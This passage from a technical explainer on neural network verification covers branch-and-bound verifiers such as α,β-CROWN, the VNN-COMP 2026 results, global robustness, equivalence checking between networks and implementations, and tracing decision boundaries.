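Suppose we want to prove that r never exceeds 1.5. The interval range [−1, 2] is too wide to show this, and the suspicious input x = 1 is a false alarm, since r(1) = 1. We split on the sign of x. When x ≤ 0, the second neuron is off and r = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. When x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and r = (x + 1) − x = 1. Together, the two cases give the true range [0, 1]. The proof needs the cancellation in the second case as well as the split, because plain intervals would subtract [0, 1] from [1, 2] there and get [0, 2], which still includes values above 1.5.

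A verifier can split on whether a neuron is on or off, or it can cut the input box in two. Neuron splitting always ends, because the network is affine once the verifier has set every unstable neuron to on or off. Box cutting has no fixed limit on the number of cuts, but it can work well when the network has few inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA List, can split the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks.

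The order of the splits matters because a split that barely tightens the bounds leaves two problems almost as hard as the original. Trying every candidate neuron would be too slow, so a common rule, BaBSR, expresses the output bound as a sum with separate terms for each neuron and uses those terms to estimate how much a split would help.

### What alpha-beta-CROWN adds

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. The α in its name is the slope in the example above. The tool adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient ascent. In r, this would move α to 1 and prove the property without splitting.

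The β concerns the information gained from splitting. In the case x ≤ 0 above, r equals x + 1. If the input box still runs from −1 to 1, the bound on r is 2, and the split seems to have achieved nothing. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) brings the split condition into the bound through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since x ≤ 0, the term −βx is never negative, and so

x + 1 ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x.

With β = 1 the bound drops to 1. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting β at any point without losing soundness. The whole procedure is complete if it runs to the end and works as an incomplete method if someone stops it early.

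Cutting planes are extra inequalities that link several neurons and hold for every real input. In r, for instance, ReLU(x + 1) is never smaller than ReLU(x), which rules out the combination of 0 and 1 that gave the lower bound of −1 in the interval calculation.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists Clip-and-Verify as new that year. This method reuses inequalities that the verifier has already computed. Each split condition gives a linear constraint on the inputs. The output bound gives another, because the verifier only has to keep checking inputs where that bound fails to prove the property. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to fit such a constraint. In r, the condition x ≤ 0 cuts the box to [−1, 0], and the verifier can then tighten every neuron's bounds with little computation.

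A box can't always match the region a constraint allows, though. On the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1 leaves a triangle, and the smallest box around that triangle is the whole square. "Complete clipping" therefore optimises a neuron's bound over the constrained set itself, which lowers the upper bound on x1 + x2 from 2 to 1 here. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for their GPU method and 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations.

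Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. In slides on the same work, Zhou and colleagues report that the time to verify a controller for a cart-pole system fell from 1,602 seconds to 142. But verification isn't always faster with fewer subproblems. On one of three other benchmarks in the slides, complete clipping raised the time from 1,581 seconds to 2,846.

### Computing the distance itself

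Earlier tools often directly computed the distance to the nearest counterexample, which a fixed-radius query doesn't return. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, adds this distance to the mixed-integer encoding as a variable d and minimises it. For the origin in Example 2, the constraints are −d ≤ x1 ≤ d, −d ≤ x2 ≤ d, the encoding of the two neurons, and y ≥ 0. The minimum is d = 0.5, with both neurons on, because x1 + x2 must then be at least 1. With only one neuron on, d must be at least 1, and with both off there is no solution.

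GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) searches the linear regions outwards from the input. It keeps a list of the borders it has found, sorted by distance, and always takes the nearest. If that border is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the answer. Otherwise, the algorithm enters the region on the other side and adds that region's borders to the list. In Example 2, all four regions touch the origin, so the search enters them at distance 0. It then finds pieces of the decision boundary at distances 0.5 and 1, and returns 0.5. On a large network, the search may have to enter a great many regions before it reaches the decision boundary.

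Fixed-radius queries can also find the distance step by step, as in the search for the largest output in Example 2. If each query halves the remaining range, ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. For Boolean inputs, the limit on the number of flipped inputs is one more cardinality constraint. If the verifier times out before the search ends, we still know that the robustness is at least the largest radius proved and at most the distance to the closest counterexample found.

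### The state of the art in VNN-COMP 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Most were not about robustness in the narrow sense of a label staying the same within a ball around an image, and some concerned controllers, power grids or database indexes. The organisers ran all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a 24-gigabyte GPU. Tools earned no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

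| Tool | Proved | Violated | Total solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |

Vibecheck was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came within 56 instances of a tool based on years of published research. The two tools use much the same techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a GPU.

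The totals somewhat overstate how well all three tools perform, because almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, the shares fall to 90.9%, 88.4% and 71.2%. The official score avoids this problem by giving every benchmark equal weight, and it puts the three tools in the same order.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
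|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
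| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Traffic signs (binarized) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Verification tools have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on some of them even with a time limit of hours. Three tools now solve all 186 instances with a limit of under two minutes per instance.

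Network size is a poor predictor of difficulty. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet they account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. Transformers multiply computed values together and use smooth functions such as softmax, and these operations are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, is credited with solving all 200 vision transformer instances, but that result needs caution because the benchmark's designers removed nearly all cases with a counterexample, so the benchmark would rarely catch a tool that wrongly reports properties as proved.

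Most of the other failures were on image classifiers: 40 on CIFAR-100, 28 on CORA, 23 on TinyImageNet and 22 on networks trained specifically to be verifiable. On the binarized traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. These solve rates also don't measure the share of images a network handles robustly, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks had been filtered to remove easy proofs.

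The importance of branching varies widely between networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It proved 120 properties on the malware benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 121, but only 54 on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN proved 139.

Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark of networks trained to be verifiable, also ran a broader test. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. For 66.04% of the images, the tool proved that the network gives the right label and keeps it when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. It timed out on 6.58%. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but the tool proved this for only 60.28%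 of the images and timed out on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so even with this much computation we can't tell which network is more robust.

### Global robustness and SABRE

Global robustness is harder to verify because the query contains two copies of the network. Bounding each copy separately gives only a loose bound on how much their outputs differ. In Example 2, f ranges from −1 to 3 on the square, so this method shows only that the outputs differ by at most 4. Tracking the difference between the copies from the start gives a much tighter bound. If the inputs differ by at most 0.1, each pair of matching ReLU outputs also differs by at most 0.1, and the two values of f differ by at most 0.2.

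Fukuda and colleagues call such a difference between matching neurons a relational neuron. RaVeN, an earlier method, propagates bounds on these differences without splitting the problem into cases. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, adds branch and bound, splitting on whether a difference is positive or negative instead of whether a neuron is on or off.

The evaluation covered 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, which leaves 498 open. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 problems that RaVeN had not, while two variants that split on individual neurons added 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, SABRE added 23, fewer than the variants' 28 and 31. The CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons, and SABRE did worst there when the two inputs had to be very close together.

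SABRE is incomplete. If we know only that the difference s between two ReLU inputs is positive, the difference between the outputs can lie anywhere from 0 to s. The exact value depends on whether each neuron is on, and SABRE never splits on that. It can therefore run out of useful splits with the property still undecided.

The word "global" also needs qualification. For ACAS Xu, the domain came from the benchmark's operating ranges. For the image networks, it was a box around a single image, in which no pixel changes by more than 12/256. A proof on such a box covers all close pairs of inputs within it but doesn't establish robustness around other images.

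### Are these the changes people care about?

A norm ball can leave out realistic changes, such as the brightening of the stop sign, and it includes countless patterns of noise that will never occur. Critics often object that proofs about such balls are therefore irrelevant. Nobody expects a camera to shift each pixel independently by up to 2/255, but drivers do meet signs in fog or with stickers on them.

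The objection weakens a proof more than it weakens a counterexample. If a change too small to see alters the label, the network depends on something other than the visible content, even if that change never occurs in practice. A proof that no such change exists, however, shows little about how the network handles fog or stickers. To get proofs about realistic changes, researchers have tried to describe those changes directly, and several VNN-COMP benchmarks do this.

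One benchmark feeds the output of a generative model to a digit classifier. The model takes an image and a short code for a type of distortion, here shearing, and produces the distorted image. The domain is a ball of codes, so a proof covers a family of slanted digits instead of a box of noisy ones. This is an improvement because the domain includes large, coordinated changes to many pixels. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding violations in 8. But each proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator has learned shearing badly, those are the wrong images, and only comparison with real sheared digits can reveal that.

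The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to compute the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. These ranges again form a box that includes images no camera position would give. The α,β-CROWN tool proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. The link to physical motion is sound, but the movements are far too small to matter to a robot, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

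A small number can't be added to a word, so safeNLP uses sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, and variants of them with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The domain is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants of one sentence, and the query is whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 failed.

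This reply is the weakest of the three. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence, so the 662 failures don't show that the classifier misreads 662 questions. A proof covers the listed variants, which we could have checked one by one, and any other paraphrase whose embedding is inside the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The verified network also excludes the language model that computes the embeddings, although much of the risk may come from that model.

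The domain matches real changes more closely when an attacker's options are easy to list. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for malware detectors that allows only changes that keep the program working, such as appending harmless bytes. Relevant changes can also be to the weights instead of the input, and the same tool can let the weights vary to cover the rounding that occurs when someone compresses a network. For rounding one layer of a digit classifier to 8 bits, it proved that 69 of 100 images keep their label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. Both kinds of change happen to deployed classifiers, which is rarely true of the pixel noise in a ball around an image.

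## Equivalence: whether two networks give the same answers

Engineers often change a network after testing it. Pruning removes neurons or weights, quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, and retraining adjusts the weights on new data. Recompilation keeps the weights but changes the program that applies them. After any of these changes, engineers want to know whether what they learned about the old network still holds for the new one. Narodytska and colleagues add two cases, in which an attacker has altered the weights or somebody has swapped two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating an image.

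### Three notions of equivalence

Functional equivalence, the strictest notion, requires two networks to give the same output on every input in the domain. It suits binary networks, whose outputs are 0 or 1. A ReLU network outputs real-valued scores, and almost any change to a weight shifts some score slightly, so researchers mostly use two looser notions. Two networks are epsilon-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than ε on the domain, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the same label the highest score. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study both notions in *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

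Neither of these implies the other. Example 2 was f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 on the square from −2 to 2, with a positive label when f is at least 0. We can compare it with two altered versions:

| Second network | Largest difference from f | Same label everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| f + 0.1 | 0.1 | No. At (0.5, 0.45), f is −0.05 and f + 0.1 is 0.05 |
| 10f | 27, at (2, 2) | Yes, because f and 10f always have the same sign |

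The first version is epsilon-equivalent to f for ε = 0.1 but not top-1 equivalent. The second is top-1 equivalent but not epsilon-equivalent for any ε below 27. Teuber and colleagues also found such mismatches in practice, among their queries about pruned digit classifiers.

A proof of epsilon-equivalence guarantees that both networks choose the same label on any input where the first network's top score leads every other score by more than 2ε, since the top score can drop by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε. Where the lead is 2ε or less, the proof does not rule out different labels.

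### Asking a solver for a disagreement

The neuron of Example 1 fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Rounding its weights and threshold to whole numbers gives A + B − C ≥ 1. The rounded neuron fires on the same four rows of the table as the original, so the two are functionally equivalent. If we instead give A a weight of 2, the condition becomes 2A + B − C ≥ 1. At A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, the new sum is 1, so the new neuron fires, but the original sum is 0.10, so the original neuron does not. The two agree on the other seven inputs.

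For larger networks we need a solver. The formula Narodytska and colleagues give for two binarized networks joins four parts with "and":

domain(x) ∧ N1(x, o1) ∧ N2(x, o2) ∧ (o1 ≠ o2).

N1 and N2 are the encodings of the two networks. They share the input variables x but have separate outputs o1 and o2. An "unsatisfiable" result proves that the networks are equivalent on the domain.

For the two neurons above, let V mean that the original fires and W that the altered one does. V is true exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. W is true exactly when A is true or when B and ¬C both are. A solver can then reason as follows:

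1. Suppose V is true and W is false. Since W is false, A is false, so V requires both B and ¬C. But then W would be true, which is a contradiction.
2. So V is false and W is true. If A were false, W would require B and ¬C, and then V would be true as well. Therefore A is true.
3. Since V is false and A is true, neither B nor ¬C can be true. The only solution is A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

Step 1 also shows that the altered neuron fires whenever the original does, so the change can only add positive answers.

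This formula dates from 2017, but the experiments published with it tested only robustness. *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) lists equivalence among the properties worth checking, but it also reports results only for robustness. The robustness experiments give a rough idea of how hard equivalence queries are. For classifiers with 500 hidden neurons, the formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. On the standard digit images, a SAT solver with a limit of 300 seconds settled 180 of 200 queries in which each pixel value could change by at most 1. An equivalence formula is likely to be much harder to solve because it contains two networks and usually allows every pixel to take any value.

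*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) extended solver-based equivalence checking beyond binarized networks. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz had already published MILPEquiv, a mixed-integer method for ReLU networks, in 2020, although the 2022 paper describes the work on binarized networks as probably the only earlier study of the problem.

A verifier that accepts only one network can still check epsilon-equivalence if we merge the two networks into a "product network" that outputs the difference of their scores. The query is then an ordinary bound on an output, but the verifier no longer has the information about which neurons correspond. The query language of Roy and colleagues instead lets us keep the networks separate and declare one "isomorphic to" the other. Their inputs and outputs must then have the same shapes, but their number types may differ, which suits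 comparing a network with its quantised version.

### Propagating the difference

Suppose retraining has changed one weight in Example 2, so that the new network is

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(0.95·x2) − 1.

We want to prove that f and g differ by at most 0.1 on the square. Separate bounds on f and g are too loose, as they are for the two copies in a global robustness query. Here, the reason is that they ignore that both networks receive the same input. If we know only that f is between −1 and 3 and g is between −1 and 2.9, we can conclude only that f − g is between −3.9 and 4.

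Differential verification instead bounds the difference between each pair of matching neurons, layer by layer. It needs a rule for weighted sums and a rule for ReLUs:

- If one neuron computes w1·x + b1 and its partner computes w2·y + b2, their difference is w1(x − y) + (w1 − w2)y + (b1 − b2). The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights.
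- ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y.

In the example, the difference between the inputs is 0. The first pair of neurons have identical sums, and the second pair's sums differ by 0.05·x2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The ReLU rule keeps the difference in that range. The output weights are the same in both networks, so f − g also lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which proves the property. The true range of f − g is 0 to 0.1.

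Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this approach in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff and refined it the same year in NeuroDiff. Their tools bound each difference above and below by linear functions of the input. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes instead.

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of symbols, each standing for an unknown number between −1 and 1. On the square, x2 equals 2e, where e is one such symbol. Weighted sums keep this form exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the method uses a linear approximation and adds a new symbol for the error. With new symbols a and b, ReLU(x2) becomes e + 0.5 + 0.5a, and ReLU(0.95·x2) becomes 0.95e + 0.475 + 0.475b.

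If we subtract the second expression from the first, most of e cancels because both networks use the same input symbols, but the error symbols a and b remain. With the other pair of neurons included, this method gives a range of −2 to 2.05 for f − g, which is tighter than the separate ranges but still too wide to prove a limit of 0.1. VeryDiff therefore computes a third zonotope for the difference, in addition to one for each network, and gets a range of −0.1 to 0.1.

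Each neuron in a pair can be always on, always off or unstable, and only three of the nine combinations need a new error symbol in the difference zonotope. If the final bounds are too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input box in half and checks each half separately. It never splits on neurons, so Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but the widths can differ because VeryDiff can pad the narrower layer with zeros.

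### Which properties benefit

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope to measure its effect. The table shows how many queries each version proved.

| Networks compared | Property | With difference zonotope | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | 150 | 149 |
| Digits, pruned | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 484 | 106 |
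| Digits, pruned | top-1 | 885 | 895 |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | top-1 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

For epsilon-equivalence, the difference zonotope helps a lot on the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs, but very little on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. With so few inputs, splitting the input box works well even with loose bounds. For top-1 equivalence, the difference zonotope makes the tool slightly worse because it takes time to compute and doesn't help.

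To see why, suppose the first network prefers label k to label j by a margin m, and we have proved that the second network's margin is smaller by at most 0.1. Then the second margin is at least m − 0.1. Top-1 equivalence has to hold for every input on which the first network chooses k, including those where m is almost 0. For those inputs, we know only that the second margin is at least about −0.1, so the label could still change. Tighter bounds on the difference bring this lower limit closer to 0, but rarely all the way. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every form of differential verification, whether or not it uses zonotopes.

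The proof succeeds if we consider only inputs where m is at least 0.1. Teuber and colleagues make this kind of restriction more intuitive by stating it in terms of the network's confidence. Many classifiers use the softmax function to convert their scores z into confidences that add up to 1, where label i has confidence e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The new network is δ-top-1 equivalent to the reference network if it gives the same label on every input where the reference network's confidence is at least δ. The property is not symmetric, because the threshold applies only to the reference network's confidence.

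Softmax isn't piecewise linear, so VeryDiff replaces the confidence condition with a simpler requirement that the top score lead every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. With two labels, the two conditions are identical. With five labels, the simpler one also admits some inputs with a confidence as low as 9/13, or 69%. Proofs are still sound because they cover more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may be a false alarm.

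The main test used small networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The detectors must select which collisions to record very quickly, so physicists would like to use pruned networks. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks, pruned each by 10% to 50%, and retrained them briefly, which gave 40 pairs to compare. They tested each pair with every combination of five input box sizes and eight values of δ, for a total of 1,600 queries.

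VeryDiff found genuine counterexamples to 1,427 of the queries and proved 77. Some of the counterexamples are unsurprising, since pruning had cut one network's accuracy from about 75% to 37%. The general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18 queries, and on queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. But VeryDiff proved 73 queries without the difference zonotope, so most of VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN in the number of proofs comes from other parts of the tool. The difference zonotope mainly saves time at useful values of δ. For one network pruned by 10%, VeryDiff proved the property for δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the difference zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the domain when it reached the ten-minute limit.

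VeryDiff also proved epsilon-equivalence more often than α,β-CROWN, in 150 cases to 121 on ACAS Xu and 352 to 175 on the pruned digit classifiers. On the digit classifiers, however, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff only 62. Every tool ran on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because its methods suit GPUs. Difference reasoning helps less the more the two networks' weights differ, so it is better suited to comparing a network with a lightly pruned copy than with a student network trained from scratch.

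### Subtracting decision structures

A counterexample shows only one disagreement, but typed affine decision structures (TADS) can describe all of them at once. A TADS resembles a decision tree in which each inner node tests a linear inequality on the inputs and each leaf holds an affine function. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) formally defines TADS and shows how to remove, without changing the function, paths that no input can follow.

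In *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, Schlüter and Nolte (2022) explain how to build one. They rewrite a ReLU network as a program in which every neuron is an if-then-else statement, then follow every path through the program with symbols in place of numbers. For Example 2, the tree tests whether x1 is positive and then whether x2 is, and its four leaves hold the four affine functions in the earlier table.

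Like affine functions, TADS are easy to add and subtract. To compare f with the retrained network g, we subtract one structure from the other, leaf by leaf. After simplification, the only remaining test is whether x2 is positive. If it is, the difference is 0.05·x2, and otherwise it is 0. Two networks are functionally equivalent exactly when every leaf of the difference that some input can reach holds the zero function. The difference also shows that f and g violate epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.06 exactly where x2 is above 1.2. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, also apply the "highest score" rule within the structure, so its leaves can hold labels. Comparing these labels shows whether two networks are top-1 equivalent.

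The number of paths in a TADS can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Nolte and colleagues consider a complete TADS infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They restrict the structure to a small part of the input space and reduce the number of input dimensions, but acknowledge that TADS still scale less well than leading verifiers. For equivalence, TADS are therefore most useful on small networks, or on a small region where another tool has already found a disagreement.

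### Two implementations of one model

So far the two networks have had different weights. A different question arises when two programs run the same model with the same weights. HuggingFace Transformers, for example, provides reference code for many language models, and vLLM runs the same models with faster, reorganised code. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, call the question of whether two such programs compute the same mathematical function implementation equivalence. Their tool, Emerge, doesn't search for an input on which the outputs differ. It tries to transform one program's computation graph into the other's by a series of justified steps:

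1. It runs both programs on the same input and records every intermediate value.
2. It matches the inputs and weights, even if one program stores a weight matrix in transposed form.
3. It merges operations of the same type whose inputs already match.
4. Where two different operations gave nearly the same values, it proposes a general rewrite rule, for instance that two differently named functions for a linear layer are interchangeable if we transpose the weights.
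5. It checks the rule, merges the operations if the rule passes, and repeats the process until the final outputs match or it reaches a limit.

This approach scales far beyond the methods above. Emerge matched the two implementations of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in 350 seconds and those of a small GPT-2 model in 11 seconds. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs, while TTrace, an earlier tool that compares execution traces, detected 7. Emerge also found eight previously unknown problems, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, when users chose certain faster attention routines, GPT-2 code ignored a setting that scales the attention weights.

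A match in Emerge is better treated as strong evidence that two programs agree than as a proof, although Zhan and colleagues say that it establishes "full functional equivalence". An SMT solver proves only the rules about simple arithmetic and rearranging arrays. Rules that involve linear layers, softmax or specialised attention routines only have to pass tests on random inputs. The graphs also come from particular runs, so Emerge can miss code that those runs never reach, which is why it missed two of the known bugs.

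Exact checks of implementations exist for computations on whole numbers with few bits. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that compares a PyTorch program with a chip design at the level of individual logic gates. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, a solver proved the two equivalent. When the developers extended both to 32-bit outputs, the solver found a mismatch.

### A transformer circuit and a symbolic program

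An equivalence query can also compare a network with a short program that humans understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the circuit in a transformer that performs a task. A circuit is a selection of the transformer's components and the connections, or edges, between them, with all other connections set to zero. Researchers usually use examples to support their account of what a circuit does. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, writes the account as a symbolic program and uses a solver to check whether the circuit's choice ever differs from the program's.

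Somani verified two circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. One has three edges and closes a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The other has six edges and chooses the right closing bracket. Somani points out that each task has only 128 possible inputs, so running them all would be enough to check equivalence. The solver adds more when checking robustness, because the circuit's choice must stay the same under every small change to its last internal values, and there are infinitely many such changes.

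At the scale of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, Somani could not find a verifiable circuit in the trained model and built one instead. The base model already used piecewise linear attention and activation functions. Somani removed its normalization layers, which barely affected its performance, and replaced the attention heads in the quotation circuit with short symbolic programs. Somani then trained the model further, allowing changes only to how it used the programs' results. This restriction mattered because ordinary training had led the small model to bypass the programs. The finished circuit has three edges and makes the same choice as the reference program on all 1,280 prompts in the domain. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

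This result is exact but narrow. It covers a fixed list of prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside that list. It also concerns only the choice between two quotation marks. The proof applies to an exported version of the circuit that calculates with exact fractions, while the PyTorch model uses rounded numbers. It doesn't show how the original model closes quotations, because Somani altered the model to make the proof possible. For the bracket task, which is the same problem with different symbols, the only exact circuit kept all 144 heads. Somani's method can therefore confirm a proposed explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple one exists.

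### Disagreements on inputs that never occur

Two networks that are not equivalent can still agree on every input that occurs in practice. The altered neuron with weight 2 disagrees with the original only at A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. If A means that a loan applicant has a mortgage and C means that the applicant has never borrowed money, no truthful application has both, so the two neurons agree on every truthful application.

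On this view the failure doesn't matter, because the domain was too large. If we add the clause (¬A ∨ ¬C) to the domain, the formula becomes unsatisfiable and the two neurons are equivalent. The argument is even stronger for images. Nearly all possible images look like static, so a failure somewhere among them is almost no evidence about how the networks behave on photographs. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so top-1 equivalence on a large domain is usually impossible to prove.

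The opposite view is that "no real input" is an assumption about people and equipment, and it can be wrong. An applicant can tick the wrong box, or a software update can change what a field means. The assumption is weakest when somebody has tampered with the network. An attacker who wants a hidden trigger would choose an input testers would never think of, so the altered network would agree with the original on all ordinary data. An equivalence query could reveal this change even though test accuracy would not.

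The first view is convincing when we can write the restriction as a formula and something enforces it, such as a check that rejects applications with both boxes ticked. The restriction then belongs in the domain. Without such a check, somebody has to judge whether the counterexample could occur. Limiting the query to confident predictions doesn't solve the problem, because a network can be highly confident about an image of static. One counterexample also doesn't show whether the networks disagree on a single input or on half the domain, so we need a counting query to find out.

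## Tracing the decision boundary

Tracing the decision boundary means finding every place in a domain where the classifier's label changes, whereas a robustness query finds only the change nearest to one input. The traced boundary gives a complete map of the classifier's decisions in that domain.

### What the boundary consists of

Nothing lies between two neighbouring Boolean inputs, so the boundary of a Boolean classifier is a set of pairs: two inputs that differ in one bit and have different labels. The eight inputs of Example 1 are the corners of a cube, and the cube's 12 edges join neighbours. Six of these edges belong to the boundary (the digits are the values of A, B and C):

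- Changing A: 000–100 and 011–111
- Changing B: 000–010 and 101–111
- Changing C: 100–101 and 010–011

Together they form a closed loop through six corners. The loop misses 001 and 110, the two inputs whose labels take two flips to change.

Black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels have 2^263 such edges, too many to list. A solver can still be used for narrower questions, such as whether changing one given pixel ever changes the label. Like a global robustness query, the query for this question contains two copies of the network.

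For a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels is the set of inputs where their scores tie and no other label scores higher. Within one linear region, both scores are affine, so their difference is too, and the inputs where they tie form a flat piece: a point if the network has one input variable, a line segment if it has two, and a polygon if it has three. Each region contains at most one piece per pair of labels, unless the two scores are identical throughout the region. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) points out that the boundary can therefore have corners overall and still be a single straight line within each region.

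In Example 2, where f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1 on the square from −2 to 2, we can find the whole boundary by setting f to 0 in each region.

| First neuron | Second neuron | f equals | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 − 1 | x1 = 1, for x2 at most 0 |
| off | on | x2 − 1 | x2 = 1, for x1 at most 0 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| off | off | −1 | none |

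The three pieces meet at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one of the neurons switches. In *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) proved that for networks of this shape, with d inputs and one hidden layer of d neurons, the boundary has exactly 2^d − 2^m flat pieces, except for special choices of the weights. Here m is a whole number that depends on the weights. In this example, d = 2 and m = 0, which gives three pieces.

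### Exact tracing on a line or a plane

Larger networks have too many regions to work through by hand, but the task is easy along a line through the input space. On the segment from (−2, 2) to (2, −1) in Example 2, the point a fraction t of the way along is (−2 + 4t, 2 − 3t).

1. Find where each neuron switches. The first does so at t = 1/2 and the second at t = 2/3, which cuts the segment into three parts.
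2. Write f on each part. It equals 1 − 3t, then t − 1, then 4t − 3.
3. Solve f = 0 on each part and keep the solutions that lie in that part. These are t = 1/3 and t = 3/4.

The label is positive at the start, negative between 1/3 and 3/4, and positive again at the end. In a deeper network, we repeat step 1 for each layer, on every part the earlier layers produced.

Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, describe a tool that does the same on a flat polygon anywhere in the input space. SyReNN stores the polygon as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order and processes the network layer by layer:

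1. Compute the layer's weighted sums at every corner.
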